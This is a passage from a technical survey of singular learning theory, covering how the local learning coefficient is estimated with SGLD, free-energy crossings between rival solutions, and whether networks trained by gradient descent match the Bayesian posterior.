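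λ̂ = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w\*)].

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/ln n, following a result of Watanabe's from 2013. The average of nLₙ(w) is then about nLₙ(w\*) + λ ln n, which matches the free energy. To keep the sampler near the solution, they replace the prior with a normal density centred on w\*, which adds a penalty of ½γ‖w − w\*‖². The steps are:

1. Start at the trained weights w\* and record the loss.
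2. Draw a small batch of examples and change the weights by (η/2)·[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w\* − w)], with the gradient computed on the batch, plus random normal noise of variance η in each weight. This is SGLD with a pull back towards w\*.
3. Repeat, discarding the early draws until the loss has stopped rising.
4. Average the loss over the remaining draws, subtract the loss at w\*, and multiply by nβ.

| Setting | If too small | If too large |
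|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The sampler doesn't spread out in time, and λ̂ is too low | The sampler becomes unstable, and λ̂ is too high or infinite |
| Number of steps | λ̂ is too low | Only computing time is lost |
| Pull γ | The sampler can drift to lower loss, even making λ̂ negative | The pull drowns out the loss, and λ̂ reflects the prior |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They check it with the acceptance probability from a related sampler that rejects inaccurate steps, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average indicates large numerical errors, which a smaller step reduces. They mistakenly reverse this advice in their appendix. In difficult cases they suggest a γ between 1 and 10.

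### Networks whose coefficients are known

Testing the estimator requires networks with a known λ. The main example is deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices with no nonlinear step in between. They compute the same functions as a single matrix, but many different choices of matrices give the same function. Aoyagi published a formula for their λ in 2024.

Suppose a network has ten inputs and ten outputs, and the correct output is always zero. With a single 10 × 10 matrix, the network has 100 weights and λ = 50. With two such matrices, it has 200 weights and the formula gives λ = 37.5. With three, it has 300 weights and λ = 33.5. Adding layers here increases the number of weights but lowers λ, because the solution becomes more degenerate.

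Lau and colleagues ran the estimator on about 550 randomly built deep linear networks with around a thousand to 100 million weights. The estimates were close to the known values, both at the correct weights and at weights found by SGD. Some runs failed because the sampler became unstable. The test is also slightly indirect, since Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all solutions, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one solution.

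Exact values are rare for networks with nonlinear layers. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function. To compute the bound, one adds up the orders of the activation function's nonzero derivatives at zero, smallest first, and counts how many fit within the number of weights leading into redundant hidden units. This count is capped at the number of weights leading out of those units. Then 2λ is at most the count plus a term for the hidden units that the correct function needs.

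For a network with one input, one output, 100 hidden tanh units and a correct output of zero, there is one item of each size 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the chosen items can total at most 100. The ten smallest add up to exactly 100, so λ is at most 5, while d/2 is 100. With a single input, the bound equals the previously known value. With more inputs, it can be too high. For the two 10 × 10 matrices above, the bound is 50, but the true value is 37.5.

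### How far to trust the sampler

No existing theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly around degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that the known guarantees hold only if the gradient doesn't grow too fast far from the solution. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast when N is 2 or more. With a loss of w⁴, for instance, a step from a large enough w overshoots zero and lands further away than it started, and the next step overshoots by even more.

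Local measurements can still work if the sampler never moves that far. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. SGLD with RMSProp, which adapts each weight's step size to its recent gradients, was the most accurate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports the same advantage over plain SGLD, again after tuning on deep linear networks.

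Adapting the step sizes also matters for keeping the estimate invariant to rescaling. Lau and colleagues rescaled two layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same. But they had to set the step sizes by hand from the known rescaling factor, because plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps.

Success on linear networks may not carry over to language models, for which nobody knows the true λ. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with the usual pull towards the solution moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the trained solution. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the prior and gave almost no information about the solution. Ji and colleagues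 instead varied one component of the model at a time, inside a region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same.

Researchers often choose sampler settings by looking for stable runs. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes one such procedure and leaves its robustness to future work. Stability is necessary, but a stable sampler can still be in the wrong region of parameter space. Estimates made with the same settings are more reliable for comparing networks than as absolute values. In such comparisons on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates of the learning coefficient and better test accuracy.

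### What the theory assumes

Watanabe's results depend on several conditions. The log-likelihood must be an analytic function of the weights, but in ReLU networks it is not analytic where a unit switches on or off. The weights must lie in a closed and bounded set, which excludes a normal prior over all real numbers. The training examples must be independent draws from one source, and their number must tend to infinity.

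A further condition, relatively finite variance, requires the variability of the log-likelihood ratio to shrink as the excess loss shrinks. It implies that all the best-fitting weights make the same predictions. The condition always holds if some setting of the weights exactly reproduces the distribution that generated the data. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. They also note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that many can be relaxed case by case.

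The practical estimator also departs from the theory by using a Gaussian pull towards w\*, which has no sharp boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that it measures the same λ for suitable γ.

λ also does not describe every aspect of generalisation. Plummer distinguishes it from the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the log-likelihoods vary under the posterior and governs the expected gap between training and test error. λ and the singular fluctuation both equal d/2 in regular models, but they can differ in singular ones.

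### The objection from finite data

The volume law describes the limit as ε approaches zero, but training uses a finite number of examples and never constrains the loss that tightly. At a realistic ε, the constant c can outweigh the exponent. Suppose two regular minima each have 1,000 weights, and the low-loss region around one is ten times as wide as the other's along 500 axes. Both have λ = 500, but the wider region has 10^500 times the volume at every small ε. At ε = 10^(−3), the narrower region would need a λ about 167 lower to match the wider region's volume.

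Slightly curved directions cause the opposite problem, because they count fully towards λ even if they hardly constrain anything. For a quadratic loss with curvatures κᵢ, Ji and colleagues' formula for the estimator becomes, in the notation used here,

λ̂ = ½ · Σᵢ nβκᵢ / (nβκᵢ + γ).

A direction adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if it is well below. In a network with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 and a million of curvature 10^(−10), the true λ is 500,500. With a million training examples and γ = 1, the estimate would be about 504.

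The number 504 is more useful for predicting what happens with a million examples, because the nearly flat directions do not yet matter. The objection is therefore stronger against the exact λ than against the estimates. But the estimates depend on n and γ, and the proof that λ is independent of coordinates does not apply to them.

The multiplicity also slows convergence. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses a²b² as a test case, with nβ set to 10,000. At that value, even perfect sampling with a and b each between −1 and 1 would give an estimate of about 0.41 for the learning coefficient instead of 0.5. Increasing nβ to 100 million would raise the estimate only to 0.45.

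Measurements on real networks are often far from the limit that defines λ. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million weights on 60,000 handwritten digits and estimated λ at around 1,000. Dividing this by nβ, about 5,450, gives how far the sampler's average loss was above the trained network's, about 0.18 nats per example. That is a substantial rise for a network that classifies nearly every training image correctly, so the estimate describes a fairly wide neighbourhood around the trained weights.

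In principle, the same sampler can recover the constant too. The average of nLₙ is the derivative of −ln Z with respect to β, so integrating it from β = 0 to β = 1 gives the whole free energy. This requires many runs instead of one, and the runs near β = 0 have to cover the entire prior.

### λ and description length

The volume law determines how many bits it takes to describe the weights precisely enough for n examples. The description must pick out a region with an excess loss of around 1/n, whose volume is proportional to n^(−λ). This takes about λ·log₂ n bits plus a constant. For the tanh network with λ = 5 and a million examples, the leading term is about 100 bits. For a regular model also with 200 weights, it would be about 2,000 bits.

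Urdshals and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this for a two-part code, which first describes a set of predictions and then encodes the data using them. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) restates the theorem. If the model can reproduce the source of the data exactly, some two-part code is longer than the ideal code by λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n nats, plus a term that stays bounded as n grows.

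Troiani and Murfet connect λ to a notion of simplicity that doesn't depend on any particular network. The Solomonoff distribution M gives a string of data the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits as its program, will output a string that begins that way. Data with short programs are therefore likely. Under Watanabe's conditions and some computability requirements, they prove that

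−ln M(data) ≤ nLₙ(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term,

where w₀ is a best-fitting setting of the weights.

The proof constructs one program that imitates Bayesian learning. It divides the parameter space into cells, picks a cell at random according to the prior, and outputs an observation using the weights at the cell's centre. Before later observations it picks smaller and smaller cells inside that one, so that the error in the log-probability of observation t is at most 1/t². These errors total at most π²/6 for any number of observations, so the probability that the program outputs any given data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian evidence.

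The theorem gives only an upper bound. A small λ guarantees a short description of the data, but a large λ doesn't rule one out, because an unrelated program might be shorter. The bounded term includes the length of the program that describes the model, which could be large.

That term explains how a complicated function can have a small λ. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1, which outputs w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1, the loss for learning f₁ is quadratic, so λ = 1/2. Near w = 0, the loss for learning f₂ grows as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. The model favours the lookup table, despite its far greater Kolmogorov complexity, because the table is already built into the model.

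A preference for small λ therefore does not by itself explain simplicity bias. Lau and colleagues accept the criticism, which they credit to Skalse, that such an explanation would be tautological. They suspect that the weights of real networks behave more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. If so, λ might track simplicity more generally, but this remains a conjecture.

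## Comparing rival solutions as data accumulate

The learning coefficient λ alone can rank two solutions only when they fit the data equally well. Rival solutions often differ in both loss and λ, and which one has more posterior probability then depends on the number of training examples, n. Watanabe's expansion of the free energy combines loss and λ into one quantity for comparing the solutions at any n.

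### The free energy of a region

The free energy of a region U of parameter space is

Fₙ(U) = −ln ∫_U ρ(w) e^(−nLₙ(w)) dw,

where ρ is the prior density and Lₙ is the average training loss, here a negative log-likelihood. The integral is proportional to the posterior probability of U, so the odds of region A against region B are e^(Fₙ(B) − Fₙ(A)), and the region with the lower free energy is the likelier one. If w\* is the best-fitting point in U, and Watanabe's conditions hold, then for large n

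Fₙ(U) = nLₙ(w\*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term.

The term nLₙ(w\*) is the total training loss at the best point. The next two terms come from the volume of weights that do nearly as well, meaning those with an excess loss of around 1/n or less, as in the derivation of the estimator for λ. The volume law gives their prior probability as c · n^(−λ) · (ln n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of this is λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n − ln c. The bounded term includes the constant ln c and random variation from the choice of training examples.

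The term λ ln n is also the excess loss that accumulates during learning. The free energy of the whole parameter space equals the total loss from predicting the training examples one at a time, using the posterior given the earlier ones. Levine states Watanabe's result that, when the model can represent the source of the data exactly, the expected excess loss on the next example after n examples is about λ/n. The sum λ/1 + λ/2 + … + λ/n is roughly λ ln n.

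### A worked crossing

Suppose solution A has λ = 2 and solution B has λ = 10, but A's loss is higher by 0.01 nats per example. If we ignore the smaller terms, the log odds of A against B are 8 ln n − 0.01n.

| Training examples | 8 ln n | 0.01n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.8 | 1 | 3.7 × 10^15 to 1 for A |
| 1,000 | 55.3 | 10 | 4.5 × 10^19 to 1 for A |
| 5,000 | 68.1 | 50 | 7.5 × 10^7 to 1 for A |
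| 7,100 | 70.9 | 71 | about even |
| 10,000 | 73.7 | 100 | 2.7 × 10^11 to 1 for B |

A holds more of the posterior until n reaches about 7,100, and B holds more after that. The change is abrupt. A is still favored by about 6,000 to 1 at 6,100 examples, but B is favored by about 8,000 to 1 at 8,100.

A's lead is greatest at n = 800. Beyond that point B should predict the next example better, since its expected excess loss of 10/n is below A's 0.01 + 2/n. B needs another 6,300 examples to cancel A's lead, and until then A has more posterior probability despite being the worse predictor.

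The neglected terms can move the crossing a long way:

- **The constant c.** Near the crossing, each new example changes the log-odds by only about 0.009. If c is 10^10 times larger for A, the crossing moves to about 9,600, and if it is 10^10 times larger for B, to about 4,400. If B's constant is more than about 6 × 10^19 times A's, A never leads at all. That is a small ratio by the standards of large networks: the two minima with 1,000 weights in the previous section had constants that differed by a factor of 10^500.
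- **The multiplicity.** If A has m = 2 and B has m = 1, the crossing moves to about 7,340.
- **The training sample.** The formula uses the loss on the actual training examples. If the difference in log-likelihood between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.14 nats per example, the total difference at the crossing has one of about 12 nats. That is enough to move the crossing by more than 1,000 examples.

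The expansion also holds only for large n, and there is no general result for how large n must be before it ranks two particular regions correctly.

### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked this on a network small enough for them to work out λ exactly. The toy model of superposition (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct it. In the main version Chen and colleagues studied, the input has six numbers, only one nonzero at a time, and the network compresses them to two. Its 18 weights are a 2 × 6 matrix and six constants added before a final ReLU.

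Each column of the matrix represents one feature as an arrow in the plane. In the relevant solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A 6-gon represents all six features, while a 5-gon leaves one out.

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5-gon with a positive constant for the missing feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Here λ is half the number of independent parameter directions that change the output. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so 17 of the 18 directions count at the 6-gon and λ is 17/2. At the 5-gon, the two coordinates of the unused arrow and its added constant can also vary freely, which lowers λ by 3/2, to 7.

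Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about n = 600. They drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each n, using a standard normal prior, and sorted the samples by polygon. The switch appeared between n = 600 and n = 700. Below about 400 examples, the sorting became unreliable, so the results there provide little evidence.

This is good evidence that the expansion can rank regions at a moderate n, at least in a tiny network. The exact position of the crossing is less certain. With the losses in the table, the two leading terms alone put the crossing at about n = 445. Halving those losses, to match the factor of ½ in the network's likelihood, would move it to about 1,010.

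Chen and colleagues also trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a 4-gon and others at posterior samples for n = 100. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the losses of known polygons, and the estimated λ rose as the loss dropped. Several runs went from variants of the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and then to the 5-gon with a positive constant. They never saw SGD go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the posterior already favours the 6-gon at 1,000 examples. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. For this network, the theory identified the solutions where training paused but would have wrongly predicted where it stopped.

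### From sample size to training time

A Bayesian phase transition occurs when one region of parameter space overtakes another in posterior probability as the sample size n grows. Training on a fixed dataset changes the weights but not n, so Watanabe's expansion does not directly predict the order in which a network passes through solutions.

Under Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, the posterior preference also switches from the first to the second at some sample size n. A switch in the posterior need not have a matching transition in training, because high loss may separate the two regions and keep training from crossing between them.

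The hypothesis also doesn't require the new solution to dominate the posterior at any n. For example, if we keep only the leading terms, the 5-gon with a positive constant overtakes the plain 5-gon at about n = 1,600. By then the posterior strongly favors the 6-gon over both, because it has the same λ and a lower loss.

Moves during training lower the loss. If the constants are equal, the posterior can switch to a solution with lower loss only if that solution has a higher λ. A training move that lowered both loss and λ would therefore contradict the hypothesis, because it would have no antecedent unless the neglected terms produced one. In the toy model, the estimated λ rose at every move that Chen and colleagues listed. Their analysis supports an antecedent for all but two of these moves. It was inconclusive for those two, which were both between variants of the 4-gon. The λ estimates are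 unreliable for the most degenerate solutions, where the sampler gave negative values, although these were in the expected order.

Rising λ only modestly supports this account, because many theories predict that networks learn simple solutions before complicated ones. Training can also pause at saddle points, where λ is undefined. Levine lists finding a suitable replacement as an open problem, starting with the stepwise drops in loss in deep linear networks.

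Agreement between a Bayesian theory and training can also depend on which runs the experimenters keep. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of the formation of copy heads, attention components that copy information from earlier in the input. Its predictions agree with networks trained by Adam only after runs that got stuck at poor minima are removed. A sampler with any noise would eventually escape such minima, but noiseless training may stay in them indefinitely. A forecast of how often real training succeeds would have to include the stuck runs.

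### A general solution that gives way to a memorising one

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off between loss and λ on a larger network, a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs (x, y), where x was a list of eight numbers and y was a linear function of x plus noise. The transformer had to predict each y from the pairs before it. The linear function for each sequence, called its task, came from a fixed list of M tasks.

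Two strategies do well on these data. Ridge regression treats every linear function as possible and estimates one from the pairs seen so far, so it also works on new tasks. The memorising strategy compares the pairs with the M known tasks and averages those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that match best. It is the most accurate strategy possible on the training distribution, but it does worse on other tasks.

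Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and trained one more on an unlimited supply of tasks. With M up to 128, the trained networks behaved like the memorising strategy, and with M of 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression. For M between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again during training, as the networks learned the general solution and then moved away from it.

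The free energy offers an explanation. With few tasks, memorising should have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so ridge regression never leads. As M grows, memorising requires a higher λ and its accuracy advantage over ridge regression shrinks. Both changes delay the point where memorising overtakes ridge regression, so ridge regression should lead for longer. In the worked example, shrinking the loss gap from 0.01 to 0.001 would move the crossing from about 7,100 examples to about 91,000.

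Carroll and colleagues checked this by estimating λ for the fully trained networks. Among those that memorised, λ rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at around the M where the temporary general solution began to appear. This is a sharper test than watching λ rise during a single run, because it relates λ to the conditions under which the effect occurs. The estimates did not fit the explanation above M = 32, where they stopped rising, possibly because the networks had memorised the tasks incompletely. Carroll and colleagues also estimated the λ of ridge regression from networks that ended training at that solution, and networks that only pass through it may implement it with different weights.

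It is harder to explain why the transformers with M of 362 or more kept behaving like ridge regression until training ended. For every finite M, the posterior must eventually shift away from ridge regression, because memorising always has a slightly lower loss and n grows faster than ln n. Carroll and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to adapt, and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, but they reach no firm conclusion. Nobody has a rule for converting training steps into an equivalent n, so the theory does not determine whether these networks should have switched by then.

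### Policies in a gridworld

Reinforcement learning trains an agent from rewards rather than correct answers, so there is no likelihood to put in the free energy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses regret in its place. A policy's regret is the best achievable expected reward minus the policy's own expected reward. The paper's generalised posterior has a density proportional to ρ(w)·e^(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) estimates the regret from n past episodes.

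Those episodes may come from earlier versions of the agent. To correct for this, the estimate multiplies each episode's shortfall in reward by the episode's probability under the policy with weights w, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's actions. Elliott and colleagues prove an expansion of the same form as Watanabe's, with regret in place of loss and a λ that describes the geometry of the regret.

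Their experiment placed an agent in a small grid with a piece of cheese as the goal. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random position in the rest. The agent passed through three policies:

1. It moved up and left with equal probability.
2. It headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

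At each change of policy, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose sharply. This matches the prediction that simple policies with high regret come before complex ones with low regret. Elliott and colleagues say the link between such Bayesian transitions and the stages of SGD is conjectural.

Treating e^(−regret) as a likelihood also makes the position of a crossing somewhat arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every difference in regret ten times as large. In the example above, that would move the crossing from n = 91,000 to n = 7,100. The order in which the policies take over is therefore a more meaningful prediction than the n at which each one does.

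### Grokking goes the other way

When a network groks, its training loss barely changes during the long delay before it generalises. If the generalising solution has the smaller λ, the leading terms give it more posterior probability at every n, so a change in which solution is more probable cannot explain the delay. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off does not explain transitions that lower λ, though they think the smaller terms might.

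Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that λ determines which of two solutions is preferred on a fixed training set, while the course of optimisation determines the delay before the network reaches it. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its input, to add two numbers modulo 53, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. After the networks had fitted the training data, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums increased. These estimates, which used only training data, gave a sign of generalisation.

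Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these don't clearly show that it falls during grokking, so the evidence for the fall comes from the sampler. For this network, the formula for the memorising solution gives a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100, while the general formula for the late solution gives about 80,900. The late value would be below 27,100 only if fewer than about 340 of the 1,024 units made distinct contributions. Cullen and colleagues allow for this possibility, but they also found that the final λ grew in proportion to the network's width, which they interpret as a sign that the extra units are not redundant. The two formulas are also hard to compare, because the one for memorising holds the hidden layer fixed and counts only changes to the output layer.

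*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports that local volume shrank while networks grokked modular arithmetic. This is compatible with a falling λ, because volume at a fixed threshold also depends on c. Similarly, Cullen and colleagues found that the total curvature of the loss rose late in training while λ kept falling.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy can predict the length of the delay before grokking. The idea comes from chemistry, where the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on its activation energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums, and 168 of them grokked. The delay was related to the change in free energy in the expected direction, but this relationship explained little of the variation in delay. In a similar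 test on 60 toy models of superposition, even the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to detect transitions.

The weak result isn't surprising, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between start and finish, not on the difference in energy between them. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers between solutions to future work.

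### Changing the data to change the winner

An intervention is a stronger test than a correlation. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the training data to change λ, then counted how many new networks learned each solution.

The task, taken from Li and colleagues, was to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but nests them wrongly, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly. Nested checks the order of the brackets, while Equal-Count only checks that the numbers match. A network that learned Nested rejects the omitted strings and scores near 1, while one that learned Equal-Count accepts them and scores near 0.

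When two solutions have equal loss, the leading terms give posterior odds of n^(Δλ) in favour of the one with the smaller learning coefficient λ, where Δλ is the difference between the two coefficients. To favour one rule, Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the λ of the other. They estimated how much λ would change at each solution if an example received slightly more weight, which they call the susceptibility. Examples whose susceptibility differs most between the two solutions are the most useful for shifting the odds.

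These examples fell into two types. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of the same kind, and the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening brackets for more than half of the string. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives no direct information about which rule is correct. Wang and Murfet made two datasets, each enriched with one type, and trained 100 networks on each.

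| Training data | Effect on estimated λ | Mean score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | — | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Fell for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as Wang and Murfet had predicted. The "almost equal" strings also shifted the results in the intended direction, but they did so by lowering λ for Nested, not by raising it for Equal-Count as planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for estimates based on very small changes.

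The experiment shows that these measurements can identify influential training data, but it is weaker evidence that λ causes the shift. "Almost nested" strings have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network has to count accurately to reject them. Training on them could therefore favour Equal-Count regardless of λ. Adding strings that are equally hard to count but don't affect the difference in λ would help separate these explanations.

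The mixed results on the original data are also hard to reconcile with the strong volume hypothesis. With 10,000 training examples, a difference of 1 in λ would give odds of 10,000 to 1. For the odds to stay between 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, the two values of λ would have to be within about 0.24 of each other, or the constants would have to cancel the difference. It seems more likely that training responds to λ much less strongly than the posterior does. Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis, not a theorem, that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours.

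They also used the method to speed up or suppress the formation of the induction circuit in a language model with three million parameters. This circuit continues phrases that appeared earlier in the text. Leaving the relevant tokens out of the training loss prevented the circuit from forming almost entirely, and giving them two or four times the usual weight made it form earlier.

### Must the simplest solution use Fourier's method?

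Even if training did favour small λ, predicting a network's behaviour would still require knowing which solutions have a small λ. Modular addition is a good test case because researchers have worked out how trained networks do it. These networks represent each number by sines and cosines of particular frequencies, which turns addition modulo p into the addition of angles.

Levine poses an open problem about the kind of network that Cullen and colleagues trained. Each hidden unit looks up one number for the input a and another for the input b, adds them, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by a fixed list of p output weights. If p is odd and there are at least 2p − 1 hidden units, the network can add perfectly using the Fourier method, in which each contributing unit's two lookup tables are waves of the same frequency, plus constants. Many other settings of the weights may also add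 perfectly.

The problem is to prove or refute that, within a fixed ball around one of these Fourier solutions, every perfect solution with the smallest local λ has this single-frequency form, ignoring units that contribute nothing. A proof would mean that the most degenerate solutions in that ball all use a method people can read from the weights. A counterexample would show that a solution can be simple, as measured by λ, without using that method. Levine suggests starting with p = 5 and nine hidden units, where computer algebra might find a solution that doesn't use the Fourier method.

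## Checking predictions against networks trained by gradient descent

Function probabilities, local volumes and learning coefficients all describe what a random draw of the weights would produce. Checking whether training produces the same thing requires training many networks and counting how often each result occurs.

### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They fixed a training set S and a small test set, usually 100 images, and identified each function by its labels on the test set. They then repeated these steps, usually between 10,000 and 1,000,000 times:

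1. Draw the initial weights from a truncated normal distribution.
2. Train until the end of the first pass through the data with no training errors, and discard any run that never gets there.
3. Record the labels that the network gives to the test set.

The share of training runs that end at a function f estimates the probability that training finds f. Mingard and colleagues compared this estimate with the Bayesian posterior P(f | S), which they calculated with the Gaussian-process approximation for very wide networks.

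Their main experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits, sorted into even and odd, and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 test images, so the average function has a posterior probability of about 10^(−30). Using squared error as the loss, they trained a million networks with SGD and drew a million functions from the posterior. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both samples. The two estimates of a function's probability usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The two samples shared 913 functions, which covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

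The two probabilities were also correlated for convolutional networks on images of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and a fully connected network on radar measurements of the ionosphere. Replacing SGD with Adam, RMSprop, Adagrad or Adadelta did not remove the correlation.

Much of this agreement comes from a few difficult images. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were almost independent, and that a handful of images accounted for most of them. Suppose a method gets one image wrong 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and never gets the rest wrong. Four functions are possible, with probabilities of 56%, 24%, 14% and 6%. Any other method with the same error rates and independent mistakes would produce the same four probabilities. The match on 913 functions is therefore closer to a match on the error rates of 100 images, most of which are near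 zero, than to 913 separate successes.

Two methods can have similar test errors and still find different functions. Mingard and colleagues also tried the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its average test error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Bayesian posterior, but only 65.8% of the SGD runs produced a function that the kernel also found. The Bayesian posterior predicted what SGD would find better than this idealised model of gradient descent did.

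### Where optimisers depart from the posterior

The posterior depends on the architecture, the prior and the data, but not on the optimiser. If two optimisers give different results on the same task, the results of at least one must differ from the posterior's. This table shows the average test errors on the digits when Mingard and colleagues trained with cross-entropy.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
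|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times as high | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, which is reasonable on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude. But the worst setting makes 2.6 times as many mistakes as the best, so a single prediction from the posterior can't be within a factor of 1.5 of both error rates. There is no obvious correction either, because larger batches increased the error with cross-entropy but reduced it with squared error.

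The agreement also weakened when the posterior was less concentrated. With 1,000 training images instead of 10,000, the functions found by sampling the posterior covered only about 40% of the Adagrad runs. Mingard and colleagues also replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and tested on 50 images. The average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks but 5.8% for the posterior. The functions common to both samples covered 99.3% of the posterior draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training therefore produced nearly all the functions that were probable under the posterior, but most runs ended in functions that were absent from the posterior sample.

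Some of that drop is a sampling effect, because two finite samples overlap less when the probability is spread over more functions. Sampling can't explain the gap in test error. Mingard and colleagues suggest that volume dominates only when it varies enough to outweigh everything else that affects training.

### What the design leaves out

The posterior in these experiments is for an infinitely wide network, while the trained networks had layers of ordinary width. A mismatch could therefore come from the optimiser or from the infinite-width approximation. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein object that the infinite-width argument does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Wenzel and colleagues, who used Monte Carlo sampling to approximate the posterior at finite width and found larger differences from SGD.

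The tasks had two classes and at most 100 test examples, because the method works only if runs produce the same function repeatedly. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs required. If the likeliest function on 100 images has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the likeliest on 200 similar images has a probability of about 1 in a million. The tasks were also easy, with errors of a few per cent, and Mingard and colleagues say the optimiser may matter more on harder ones.

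Stopping as soon as the training error reaches zero affects the results somewhat. When training with Adam continued for another 64 passes, the test error fell from 2.20% to about 1.7%, and the probabilities of individual functions moved closer to the posterior.

The choice of loss affects what the comparison can show. With cross-entropy, the posterior requires a further approximation that underestimates probabilities, and Mingard and colleagues multiplied their estimates by a constant to compensate. The constant was 3.59 for the digits but about 115,000 for the film reviews, so the film-review comparison tests the relative odds of functions, not their absolute probabilities. With squared error, the posterior is exact for the Gaussian process, but it requires every training output to be close to 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. Guess and check requires only that outputs have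 the correct sign. The stricter condition might make the posterior generalise better than guess and check.

### Guess and check against SGD

Guess and check avoids the infinite-width approximation but is only practical with tiny training sets. Chiang and colleagues used it to argue that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture. When they compared networks with similar loss, corrected for the scale of the weights, those found by guess and check had about the same test accuracy as those found by SGD.

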